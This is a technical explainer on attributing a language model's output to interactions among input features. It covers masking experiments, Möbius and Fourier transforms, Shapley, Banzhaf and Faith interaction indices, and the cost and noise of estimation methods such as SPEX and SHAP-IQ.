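# Finding the input interactions that drive a language model's output with sparse Möbius and Fourier transforms

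## Masking a model's input and measuring what changes

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by tracing it back to parts of the input. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far. Its user may want to know which words in a film review or logic puzzle, or which of forty documents retrieved for a question, affected the output. Many attribution methods hide some of the input, run the model again and measure how the output changes. These methods don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on a model that a company offers only over the internet.

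Most of these methods give each part of the input a single score, which can't capture effects that depend on several parts together. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) ran the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" through a version of the language model BERT that judges the sentiment of film reviews. The sentence scored +0.98, strongly positive, but −0.96 when "never" was hidden. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score on their own, but together they raise it by a lot because "never fails" is praise.

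Invented numbers show what happens when each word can have only one score. Suppose the output is 0 with both words hidden, −0.5 with only "never" visible, −0.5 with only "fails" visible, and +0.8 with both visible. Adding the two separate effects predicts −1.0, which is 1.8 below the true value. That difference comes from the two words together, but a method with one score per word has to include it in the individual scores, usually by splitting it equally. Each word then scores −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4, which is mildly positive even though each word alone lowers the output. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report in *SPEX* that methods that score words individually also credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment in the real sentence.

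### The vocabulary of a masking experiment

A *feature* is one part of the input that the experimenter can hide, such as a word, a sentence, a document or a patch of an image, and n is the number of features. A *mask* is a choice of which features to keep, written as a string of n digits, with 1 for kept and 0 for hidden. For the six-word review, the mask 110111 hides "never". S is the set of features kept, and the *value function* f(S) is the single number measured from the model when only those features are visible.

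A set of features has an *interaction* when its effect is not the sum of the effects of its smaller subsets. The *order* of the interaction is the number of features in the set. The leftover 1.8 above is an interaction of order two.

The original SPEX paper, by Kang and colleagues, defines S in two opposite ways. It first defines S as the set of features replaced with a placeholder, so that S = {3} hides "never". A paragraph later, it defines S as the set of positions where the mask has a 1, and a 0 means hidden. Swapping the two conventions changes the signs of some interaction coefficients. Here, a 1 always means that the feature is kept.

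A full record of the value function lists f(S) for all 2ⁿ masks. Six words give 64 masks and twenty give about a million, which is still feasible with a small model. Forty would take 35 years at a thousand runs a second. In the 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues noted that GPT-4 then accepted about 8,000 words, and that nobody could run it 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times or interpret 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ coefficients. Recovering an arbitrary function requires testing every mask, because its value on an untested one could be anything. All the practical methods therefore assume that the value functions of trained models are not arbitrary.

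So researchers run the model on a manageable sample of masks and fit a *surrogate*, a simple function that predicts f on the remaining masks. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model answer a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. They deleted random subsets of the sentences 32 times and fitted a linear surrogate with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. The answer depended on two sentences, and removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone. One score per sentence was enough for that answer, so interactions should be tested for rather than assumed.

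Three kinds of one-score-per-feature explanation, or *marginal attribution*, come up constantly:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a sparse linear surrogate to random masks and gives more weight to masks that hide little, so that the fit is best near the original input.
- The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, credit each with the change in f at the moment it appears, and average over all orders. The scores add up to the difference between the full input and the empty one. SHAP is the usual software for estimating them.
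- The Banzhaf value averages the same change over all subsets of the other features, each subset counting equally.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree when there are two features (both give the +0.4 above), but they diverge as n grows. A random order is equally likely to reveal a given word second, fiftieth or last, so the Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight. Nearly all subsets of a hundred features contain about fifty, so the Banzhaf value mostly describes what a word adds to a half-hidden text. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) adjusted this by also computing a Banzhaf-type value in which each feature had only a 10% chance of being visible.

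### Scoring a surrogate

*Faithfulness* measures how well the surrogate $\hat f$ predicts the value function:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(\hat f(S) - f(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\,\big)^2}$$

Both sums run over all 2ⁿ masks, and $\bar f$ is the average of f over them. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In practice, one estimates the sums from a sample of masks. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 fresh random masks per input to test SPEX.

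In their 2024 paper on the Möbius transform, Kang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for R², dividing by the sum of f(S)² without first subtracting the mean. They note that they generally set f up to have mean zero, which makes the two formulas agree. Otherwise, their formula gives a higher R², so it is worth checking which formula was used for a reported value. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which is high when the surrogate puts the masks in the right order, even if the sizes of the effects are off.

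A surrogate can have an excellent R² and still be wrong about the model's output on the text the user typed, because R² is measured on uniformly random masks, which hide each feature with probability one half. With a hundred features, practically every mask keeps between 35 and 65 of them. The full input is only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, and so is the input with a single word missing.

### What to treat as one feature

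The unit to mask depends on what is being studied. Kang and colleagues used words for film reviews and the reading-comprehension dataset DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. They divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into a grid of 6 by 8 patches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences and treat the choice as dependent on the application.

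Larger units mean fewer features and so fewer runs of the model, but interactions within a unit can't be detected. If each sentence of a review is one feature, the words in "never fails" are always masked or kept together, so no analysis of the masks can find the interaction between them.

One way to have both is to start with large units of text and split only some of them. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) score paragraphs or sentences first, then split a few of them into phrases or words. Enouen and colleagues go from documents to sentences to words in the same way. This saves a lot of work, but both methods choose what to split by marginal scores, so they can miss interactions. A sentence that helps on its own but hurts in combination with another can average out to a score near zero, in which case it isn't split further.

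Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the user exclude from the features punctuation, common function words, template text such as "Context:" and the question itself. This is usually sensible. Hiding the question, for example, mainly shows that the model can't answer without it.

### How to hide a feature

The simplest way to mask text is to delete it, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. The alternative is to put a placeholder in the same position. For text, Kang and colleagues use the unknown-word token (a token is a word or part of a word that the model processes as a unit). Enouen and colleagues use the padding token, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the end-of-sequence token. Deletion and written placeholders require only the ability to send text to the model, so they work on closed systems.

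Two further methods need the model's weights, or at least control over how it runs. The first replaces a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. The second edits the attention mask so that the rest of the network ignores the token's position. Another option is to average the output over plausible substitutes for the hidden word, but this requires a second model to propose the substitutes and several runs for every mask. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related probabilistic approach. It removes the information that a prompt token contributes to the conditional probability of the response, without putting a placeholder in the token's place.

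Images are usually masked with a black patch or a blur. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) points out that blurring removes fine detail but leaves the coarse pattern. A model may therefore still detect a brown dog-sized shape.

The way a word is hidden can change f(S). Deleting "never" from the review leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "never" with a placeholder leaves a gap, which the model may fill with a guess.

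### Which number to read

The value function has to return one number, but a language model returns text or a long list of probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the step that converts this output into one number a scalarizer. The table lists the common scalarizers. A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before converting the scores into probabilities.

| Number read | Typical use | Access needed |
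|---|---|---|
| Logit of one class | Classification, such as sentiment | The classifier's raw scores |
| Log-probability of one answer minus that of another | True/false and multiple-choice questions | Log-probabilities of the candidate answers |
| Average log-probability of the original answer | Free text | The probability of each token in an answer that the user supplies |
| Similarity of the new answer to the original one | Free text | The output text only |

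Kang and colleagues took the logit of the positive class for film reviews. To study how GPT-4o mini, a closed model, went wrong on a true-or-false puzzle, they subtracted the log-probability of "False" from that of "True". For questions with free-text answers they used the third row of the table. Let the model's answer to the full input be the tokens y₁ to y_ℓ, and let x_S be the input with only S visible. Then

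$$f(S) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p\,(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1},\, x_S)$$

The same quantity with its sign reversed is the log-perplexity of the answer. The answer stays fixed under every mask, so the experiment measures how much less likely the original answer becomes and does not show what the model would write instead. Fixing the answer also takes less computation than generating a new one for each mask, because the model can score existing text in one pass but has to generate new text token by token.

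Cohen-Wang and colleagues also attribute a single statement from a longer response by scoring only that statement's tokens, given everything the model wrote before them. *DeltaTrace* lets the target for a reasoning model be any chosen span or the full response, including the reasoning.

With text-only access, the experimenter has the model generate a new answer under each mask and measures how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several similarity measures on summarization and question answering. Explanations based on log-probabilities performed best regardless of which measure was used to evaluate them, and the researchers recommend using log-probabilities wherever they are available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of two texts, produced explanations closest to those based on log-probabilities. In a survey of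 88 machine-learning practitioners, participants rated the BERTScore explanations as more faithful than the log-probability ones, though the survey measured how faithful the explanations seemed to people.

The scale matters more for interactions than for single scores. Suppose an answer has probability 0.001 with two documents hidden, 0.01 with either one visible, and 0.1 with both visible. Each document multiplies the probability by ten, so on a log scale their effects add exactly and there is no interaction. On the probability scale, each document alone adds 0.009 and the two together add 0.099, so most of the joint effect is interaction. Both results are correct, because whether two documents interact depends on the value function, and the answer can differ between f and log f. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the whole response, because a linear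 surrogate fitted to p itself could predict values outside the range from 0 to 1.

### The trouble with damaged text

A text with half its words missing is unlike anything a language model normally processes. An explanation built from thousands of such texts may therefore describe how the model handles incomplete text rather than how it handles the original.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the most careful version of this argument. They argue that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data it partly reflects other things. In their example, BERT is trained to classify single words by sentiment and then explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask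 token alone. No training example contained that token, so the output depends on the random starting weights and the training settings. They reject the weaker objection that when a model's confidence falls on a masked input, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the fall. For one particular trained model, they reply, the cause is clear, because the output changed when the features were replaced.

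They also measured how the method of hiding tokens affects accuracy. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two standard datasets, with ten random seeds each, hid 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of hiding them. Each method hid the same tokens, so any gap in accuracy must come from the method. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did, and deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than editing the attention mask did. Accuracy with averaging over plausible substitutes was often more than ten points below that of the best method, even though one would expect averaging to look the most natural.

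Those models are small by present standards, and BERT's original training included a mask token. Most large language models predict the next token from left to right and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is about diffusion language models, which instead learn by filling in masked tokens at every position, so the mask token comes to mean "no information here". Left-to-right models never learned to treat padding or zero embeddings that way. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, from the same month, states that a mask token hides a word from a large language model without such artefacts. On the evidence above, that is too optimistic, at least for a model that was not trained with the token.

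Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a bias in which predictions drift towards one class as more of the input is hidden. In brain scans, blacking out irrelevant regions changed a correct prediction of "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. Their tests include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string UNKWORDS. In their experience, the bias gets worse as the share of hidden features grows.

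When masking shifts the output gently at first and then steeply as more words are hidden, hiding two words no longer shifts it by twice as much as hiding one, and every pair of words in the text acquires the same small, spurious interaction. Interactions would stay the same if masking shifted every output equally, or if the shift grew in proportion to the number of hidden words, which would only add the same small amount to each word's individual score.

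One reply to the objection is that the method is meant to measure the effect of removal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. By that definition the explanation is correct about f, but it is still unclear how closely f relates to the model's behavior on the undamaged text. The relation may be close when the method removes whole documents, since a question with three retrieved documents instead of five is an ordinary prompt. The reply is much weaker when the method removes single words.

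Another approach is to keep the masked texts close to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set a small limit on how many units they hide at once, partly because earlier work found that this makes explanations more accurate near the real input. R² as defined above is poorly suited to this approach because it scores a surrogate almost entirely on texts with about half their units hidden.

A more thorough remedy is to train the model on masked text, so that masked inputs resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every example to the training data. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, the differences between masking methods nearly vanished, and accuracy on ordinary test data fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. However, this is impossible with a closed model, and with an open one it explains the retrained model's answers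 rather than those of the deployed model.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear adjustment to its logits, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on clean inputs. Preferably, a separate adjustment is fitted for each fraction of features masked. In their tests, this often matched or beat retraining. The method requires access to the logits. Its target is also a little odd, because the adjustment is fitted to recover the original prediction even when the masked words were the evidence for it. A single linear map cannot restore evidence missing from a particular input, so it mostly corrects the general shift in predictions caused by masking, which is the part that produces spurious interactions.

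None of these methods hides a word without changing something else about the text. The easiest safeguard is to run the experiment twice, once with deletion and once with a placeholder, and to trust the interactions that appear both times. Kang and colleagues used the unknown-word token for all their text experiments with SPEX, so their results don't show how many of the interactions they found would also appear with a different masking method.

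## Writing the output as a sum of interactions

The full list of 2ⁿ outputs contains every interaction, but they are hard to see because each output mixes the effects of all the visible features. A transform rewrites the list as 2ⁿ coefficients, one per set of features. The transform is invertible, so it loses no information. If most coefficients are close to zero, the few large ones give a short description of how the output depends on the input.

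A two-word example with rounder numbers than "never fails" has an output of 0 when both words are hidden, −1 when only one word is visible, whichever it is, and +1 when both are visible.

### AND functions and the Möbius transform

The Möbius transform writes the value function as a sum of AND functions. The AND function of a set T is 1 when every feature in T is visible and 0 otherwise. With M(T) for the coefficient of T and |T| for the number of features in it, the transform and its inverse are

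$$M(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|} f(S), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} M(T)$$

The coefficient of the empty set is f(none) = 0. For a single word, the formula on the left subtracts f(none) from the output with only that word visible, which gives −1 for each word. For the pair, it gives f(both) − f(word 1) − f(word 2) + f(none) = 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. The two single-word coefficients add up to −2, and the pair's coefficient raises the total to +1, which is the output with both words visible.

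The inverse gives the output for a mask as the sum of the coefficients whose sets contain no hidden feature. Hiding word 1 removes its own coefficient, −1, and the pair's coefficient, 3, which leaves an output of −1. In their 2024 paper, Kang and colleagues read the "never fails" review this way, where hiding "never" removes every interaction that includes it.

An experimenter who has run all 2ⁿ masks can compute all the coefficients together. In the two-word example, the outputs are 0, −1, −1, 1, in the order none, word 1, word 2, both. Subtracting each output without word 1 from the matching output with it gives 0, −1, −1, 2. Doing the same for word 2 on this new list gives the coefficients, 0, −1, −1, 3. With n features, this takes about n·2ⁿ steps, a trivial amount of computation compared with running a language model 2ⁿ times.

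A Möbius coefficient depends only on masks that hide everything outside its set. In a text of 100 words, the coefficient of a pair is calculated from the model's outputs on four versions of the text, each with at least 98 words hidden. The doubts about damaged text therefore apply fully to low-order Möbius coefficients.

### Parity functions and the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform uses parity functions, also called XOR functions. The parity function of a set T is +1 when an even number of its features are visible (zero counts as even) and −1 when the number is odd. The transform and its inverse are

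$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Both sums run over all 2ⁿ sets, and |S ∩ T| is the number of visible features in T. The parity function of the empty set is always +1, so its coefficient is the average output, −1/4 in the example. For word 1 the formula gives (0 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −1/4, and word 2 has the same coefficient. The pair's coefficient is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4, which is half the difference between the average output when both words or neither are visible (+1/2) and the average when exactly one is (−1).

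A negative coefficient on a single word means that the word raises the output on average, because its parity function is −1 when the word is visible. Using 0 for kept and 1 for hidden, instead of the reverse, would flip the sign of every coefficient on an odd number of features and leave the others unchanged.

Each Fourier coefficient is computed from all the outputs, so F(T) describes the effect of T averaged over all combinations of the other words, while M(T) describes its effect when the other words are absent. For example, word 1 lowers the output of an empty text by 1 and raises the output of a text that already contains word 2 by 2. Its Möbius coefficient is −1, the effect on the empty text. Multiplying its Fourier coefficient by −2 gives the average of the two effects, +0.5.

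Parity functions are also *orthonormal*. The product of two different ones averages to 0 over all masks, and the square of any one averages to 1. As a result, the squared coefficients add up to the variance of the output, a fact known as Parseval's identity:

$$\frac{1}{2^n} \sum_S \big(f(S) - \bar f\,\big)^2 = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} F(T)^2$$

In the example the variance is 11/16. Each word contributes 1/16 and the pair contributes 9/16, so the best surrogate without interactions has an R² of only 2/11, about 0.18. Dropping a Fourier coefficient from a surrogate raises its mean squared error by exactly the square of that coefficient, so the best surrogate with a given number of parity terms keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. This rule does not hold for AND functions. Dropping the pair's Möbius coefficient of 3 makes the surrogate predict −2 for the full text, and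 the other coefficients then need refitting to reduce the error.

### Converting one into the other

If x is a feature's digit in the mask, the parity function of that feature is 1 − 2x. The parity function of a set is the product of these terms over its members. Expanding the product gives a sum of products of digits, which are AND functions, each multiplied by a power of −2. Collecting the terms for each set gives the conversion that Kang and colleagues use in the SPEX paper. The second formula below converts in the opposite direction and follows from the same algebra.

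$$M(T) = (-2)^{|T|} \sum_{R \supseteq T} F(R), \qquad F(T) = (-1)^{|T|} \sum_{R \supseteq T} \frac{M(R)}{2^{|R|}}$$

The sums cover T and every larger set that contains it. For word 1, the first formula gives −2 × (−1/4 + 3/4) = −1, and for the pair it gives 4 × 3/4 = 3.

A value function with no interactions above order three in one basis has none above order three in the other. But the number of nonzero coefficients, and therefore the sparsity, can differ greatly between the two. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when five particular documents are all visible. This function has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, equal to 1, but 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each 1/32 in size. The reverse happens with a pure parity function of five features, which has one nonzero Fourier coefficient, equal to 1, and 32 nonzero Möbius coefficients, the largest of which is 32 in size.

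### What a single score per word leaves out

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both divide each Möbius coefficient among the members of its set, as Kang and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper:

$$\text{Shapley}(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{M(T)}{|T|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf}(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{M(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}$$

The Shapley value divides the whole coefficient equally among the features in the set. The Banzhaf value gives each feature in a large set much less, for example 1/16 of the coefficient in a set of five, because a random mask rarely leaves all five features visible.

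Each word in the example scores −1 + 3/2 = +0.5 under either rule, although each word alone lowers the output. The Fourier versions of the formulas show where the interaction went:

$$\text{Shapley}(i) = -2 \sum_{R \ni i,\ |R|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(R)}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf}(i) = -2F(\{i\})$$

The pair's coefficient of 3/4, the largest in the example, appears in neither. If it were 0, the four outputs would be −0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. There would be no interaction at all, and both words would still score +0.5. In general, the Banzhaf value ignores every Fourier coefficient above order one, and the Shapley value ignores every one of even order. (A summary table in the SPEX paper omits the factor −2 from the Shapley formula; the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

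A single score per feature can reflect interactions if it is unsigned. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists one such score, the *influence* of a feature, which is the sum of F(R)² over all sets R that contain it. Squares can't cancel, so each word in the example gets 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, with the 9/16 coming from the pair. But influence doesn't show whether a word helps or hurts.

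### Indices for sets of features

A user may want scores only for single features and pairs. If the value function contains an interaction among three features, its effect has to be assigned to those smaller sets, and interaction indices differ mainly in which sets they assign it to. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) analyses these methods as policies for distributing interactions among the sets that an explanation can show.

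The game-theoretic literature generally imposes three requirements on the scores. They should add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and the empty input (completeness), a requirement that Banzhaf-type scores fail. The scores for a weighted sum of models should be the same weighted sum of the models' scores (linearity). A set should score 0 if one of its features never affects the output (null feature). Many scoring methods can meet these three requirements. Researchers have proposed further ones, but they conflict, so no method satisfies them all.

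In the table below, ℓ is the highest interaction order in the explanation, and t and r are the sizes of T and R. The Möbius coefficients come from the Fourier coefficients by the conversion above.

| Index | Score of the set T | What it is designed to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction index | $(-2)^t F(T)$ | The joint effect of T, averaged over all masks of the other features |
| Faith-Banzhaf | $(-2)^t \sum F(R)$ over $R \supseteq T$ with $r \le \ell$ | The outputs on all masks, each mask counting equally |
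| Faith-Shapley | $M(T)$ plus a share of each larger $M(R)$ with $r > \ell$ | The outputs, with nearly full and nearly empty masks counting most, and the total exactly |
| Shapley-Taylor | $M(T)$ if $t < \ell$; $\sum M(R)/\binom{r}{\ell}$ over $R \supseteq T$ if $t = \ell$ | The Möbius coefficients below order ℓ, and the total |

The share in the Faith-Shapley index is the least obvious of these. Kang and colleagues give the full formula as

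$$M(T) + (-1)^{\ell-t}\, \frac{t}{\ell+t} \binom{\ell}{t} \sum_{R \supset T,\ r > \ell} \frac{\binom{r-1}{\ell}}{\binom{r+\ell-1}{\ell+t}}\, M(R)$$

When ℓ = 1, the fraction in front is 1/2 and the ratio of binomial coefficients is 2/r, so the expression reduces to the Shapley value.

Two papers from the same research group print different formulas for the Banzhaf interaction index. The SPEX paper starts from the definition in Möbius form, in which each larger set R contributes M(R)/2^(r−t), and substitutes the Fourier conversion. The coefficient F(R) then appears once for every set between T and R, with alternating signs. These terms cancel unless R is T itself, which leaves (−2)^t F(T). Butler and colleagues print −2F(T) for sets of every size, which holds only for single features. In the two-word example, there are no other words to average over, so the index of the pair must equal its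 Möbius coefficient, 3. The formula in the table, (−2)^t F(T), gives 4 × 3/4 = 3, while −2F(T) gives −1.5.

The Faith-Banzhaf scores are the Möbius coefficients of the order-ℓ surrogate with the smallest average squared error. By Parseval's identity, this surrogate keeps every Fourier coefficient up to order ℓ and drops the rest. When ℓ is 1, both words in the example again score +0.5, and the constant is −0.75.

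With two words and ℓ = 2, the explanation can include every interaction, and every index in the table gives the pair a score of 3. Adding a third feature shows how the indices differ. Suppose the output is 1 when three documents are all visible and 0 otherwise, and the explanation may show only single documents and pairs.

| Index with ℓ = 2 | Each document | Each pair | Sum of scores with 0, 1, 2 and 3 documents visible |
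|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1 |
| Faith-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 0, −1/6, 1/6, 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 1/8) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8, −1/8, 1/8, 7/8 |

The true outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor splits the triple equally among the three pairs and leaves the single documents at zero, so a reader sees three pairwise interactions that don't exist. Both Faith indices fit the outputs more closely on average, but they give single documents negative scores even though no document ever lowers the output. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 1/8 on every mask, including the full input, which is the one the user asked about.

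These numbers are all correct for a second-order explanation, which has to approximate the three-way interaction using terms that involve at most two features. So a negative score for a single feature, such as a document, may be compensating for a higher-order interaction. This is easy to test directly by running the model with only that feature visible.

### Noise, and which transform to use

Measured outputs are noisy. For example, if the value function compares newly generated answers with the original, its value can differ between runs on the same mask. The many small coefficients that a sparse surrogate leaves out also act like noise.

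Suppose each output has an independent error with variance σ². A Möbius coefficient of order d is a signed sum of 2^d outputs, so its error has variance 2^d σ², which is 4σ² for a pair and 32σ² for a set of five. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the outputs over all 2ⁿ masks, so its error has variance σ²/2ⁿ, or σ²/4 with two words. Because the Fourier basis is orthonormal, the squared errors of all the coefficients add up to the average squared error of the outputs, so the transform can't amplify noise. Kang and colleagues, who worked on the Möbius transform in 2024, give this as their reason for using the Fourier transform in SPEX.

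Möbius coefficients are still easier to read, because most people can understand "these two words together add 3" but not a weight on the parity of two words. Estimating the Fourier transform doesn't rule out using them, since AND interactions are straightforward to compute from a Fourier surrogate, as Kang and colleagues point out.

The conversion still multiplies errors by 2^d, but the initial errors are much smaller. If each Fourier coefficient is an average over N masks, its noise variance is about σ²/N. A Möbius coefficient of order three that comes from a single Fourier coefficient then has a variance of about 64σ²/N. For 10,000 masks, this is 0.0064σ², compared with 8σ² for the same coefficient measured directly from eight outputs.

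The weakness of this approach is that it extrapolates. Low-order Möbius coefficients describe the model's output on nearly empty texts, which random masks of a long input almost never produce. Four runs of the model are enough to check a pair's coefficient, and repeating them a few times reduces the noise.

Readable coefficients can also give a one-sided picture. Butler and colleagues derive a conversion from Fourier coefficients to OR interactions, where the function of a set is 1 if any of its features is visible. The two-word example has OR coefficients of 2 for each word and −3 for the pair. These reproduce the same four outputs as the Möbius coefficients of −1, −1 and 3, but with all the signs reversed. The Möbius coefficients describe changes from the empty text, where each word lowers the output and the pair more than makes up for it. The OR coefficient of a single word is how much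 the output falls when only that word is removed from the full text. By this measure each word helps, and their joint effect is less than the sum of their separate effects. The OR version may well be more relevant to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer to the full text, so it makes sense to compute both before calling a pair synergistic or redundant.

### Methods that list every interaction

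The older way to estimate interactions is to score every set of features up to a chosen order. There are 1,350 non-empty sets of up to three features when n is 20, 166,750 when n is 100, and about 167 million when n is 1,000.

Regression is the most direct of these methods. Each mask is a row of a table, and each listed set is a column that contains 1 where all the set's features are visible. Kang and colleagues estimated the Faith-Banzhaf index from uniformly random masks with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little. For Faith-Shapley, they used a regression that gives more weight to masks with very few or nearly all features hidden. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that an ordinary least-squares fit takes time on the order of N·n^(2k) for N masks, n features and interactions up to order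 k. With 100 features, moving from pairs to triples therefore multiplies the time by about 10,000.

In the SPEX experiments, Kang and colleagues ran the Faith indices up to order four on inputs of 8 to 15 features, up to order three on 16 to 31, and up to order two on 32 to 63. On larger inputs, they ran only methods with one score per feature. The size of the regression explains these limits fairly well. Order four would need 36,456 columns at 31 features, and order three would need 41,727 at 63. Each mask supplies one row, and the experiments used only 21,504 and 27,648 masks at those sizes. A regression with more columns than rows has no unique solution without a penalty. At 1,000 features and order three, the table for their 43,008 masks would have about 7 trillion entries.

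SHAP-IQ avoids the regression by using every output for every set. As Thies and colleagues describe it, for a set T the method gives each output a plus sign if the mask hides an even number of the features in T and a minus sign if it hides an odd number, then weights the signed outputs and averages them. This is fast for each set and correct on average, but the estimates can vary widely. Thies and colleagues prove that for the Shapley interaction index, with every mask size equally likely, the variance for a set of t ≥ 2 features out of n can grow in proportion to n^(t−1)/N. At 100 features, the bound for a triple is on the order of 100 times the bound for a pair.

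The Banzhaf interaction index does better in this respect because it weights all masks equally. The same collection of uniformly random masks can be used for every set, and the variance is at most 4^t/N times the largest squared output, for any n. This matches the formula (−2)^t F(T), because the estimate is an average over the masks multiplied by a factor of size 2^t.

SVARM-IQ refines the same idea by stratification: it sorts the masks into groups and averages within each group before combining them, which makes the estimates vary less. It still has to estimate a value for every listed set. Kang and colleagues used it to compute the Shapley-Taylor index and found that it could not finish within thirty minutes on their two question-answering datasets. KernelSHAP-IQ returns to regression. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but say it needs impractically many masks to fit all the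 higher-order terms.

A timing experiment in the 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues shows that listing every possible interaction can be infeasible even when the function has few of them. Their test functions had only ten nonzero Möbius coefficients, all of order five. Yet neither SHAP-IQ nor a LASSO regression for the fifth-order Faith-Shapley index was feasible above 100 features. At 100 features there are more than 75 million sets of five, and both methods had to consider all of them to find the ten with nonzero coefficients. Butler and colleagues left SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ out of their comparisons, on inputs of 60 to 512 features, for the same reason.

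LASSO over low-order Fourier terms is the best of the listing methods for many purposes. It fits the parity functions of all sets up to order d:

$$\hat F = \underset{\tilde F}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{S} \Big( f(S) - \sum_{|T| \le d} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} \tilde F(T) \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{|T| \le d} |\tilde F(T)|$$

The first sum is over the sampled masks, and λ is the weight of the penalty, so a larger λ gives a sparser surrogate. The penalty lets LASSO work with more columns than masks, provided that few coefficients matter, but the computer still has to search every column. Kang and colleagues report that this method usually gives a more faithful surrogate than their regressions for the Faith indices, which use AND functions.

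AND functions and parity functions up to the same order can express exactly the same surrogates, so plain least squares would give the same predictions with either. Adding a penalty makes the choice of basis matter, because the penalty favors functions that are simple in that basis. Parity columns are also nearly uncorrelated on random masks, while the AND column of a triple is 1 in only an eighth of the rows and overlaps heavily with the columns of its own pairs.

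### When listing is still the right choice

Many practical inputs are small enough to run the model on every mask. A question with ten retrieved documents has 1,024 masks, and running them all gives every coefficient without sampling or assuming sparsity. Each additional feature doubles the number of runs, and Thies and colleagues evaluated every mask only for inputs of up to 25 features.

When the full set of masks is too large, listing the interactions still works for a few dozen features if low orders are enough. Pairs can be computed beyond the limit of about 20 features usually given for interaction indices. Thies and colleagues repeated an experiment on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, with about 60 to 72 image patches and text tokens as features. The original method, which fits a second-order Faith-Banzhaf index by linear regression, ran without difficulty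 because 72 features have only 2,628 single features and pairs. Their own tree-based method produced better explanations. In their wider benchmark, a linear model with listed interactions was often competitive with the trees and sometimes beat them, until the number of features or the order made it impractical.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would use n and the highest plausible order to decide whether to solve the LASSO directly. Counting the columns first is sensible because ordinary regression software can easily handle a few thousand, but tens of thousands require a penalty and more time.

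The list must also include interactions of high enough order. A list that stops at pairs has no entry for a triple, so depending on the index, it spreads the triple's effect over pairs or adds it to the scores of single features, as with the three documents. Comparing the R² of the second-order and third-order surrogates on fresh masks shows whether this is happening. If the third-order R² is much higher, the pair scores from the shorter list are unreliable on their own.

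## Checking that only a few interactions matter

Listing every interaction becomes impractical somewhere between a few dozen and a hundred features. Faster methods avoid the list by assuming that the coefficients have some structure:

- A value function is *sparse* if only a few of its coefficients are not close to zero.
- It is *low degree* if only small sets of features have large coefficients.
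- It is *hierarchical* if, whenever a set has a large coefficient, its subsets do too.

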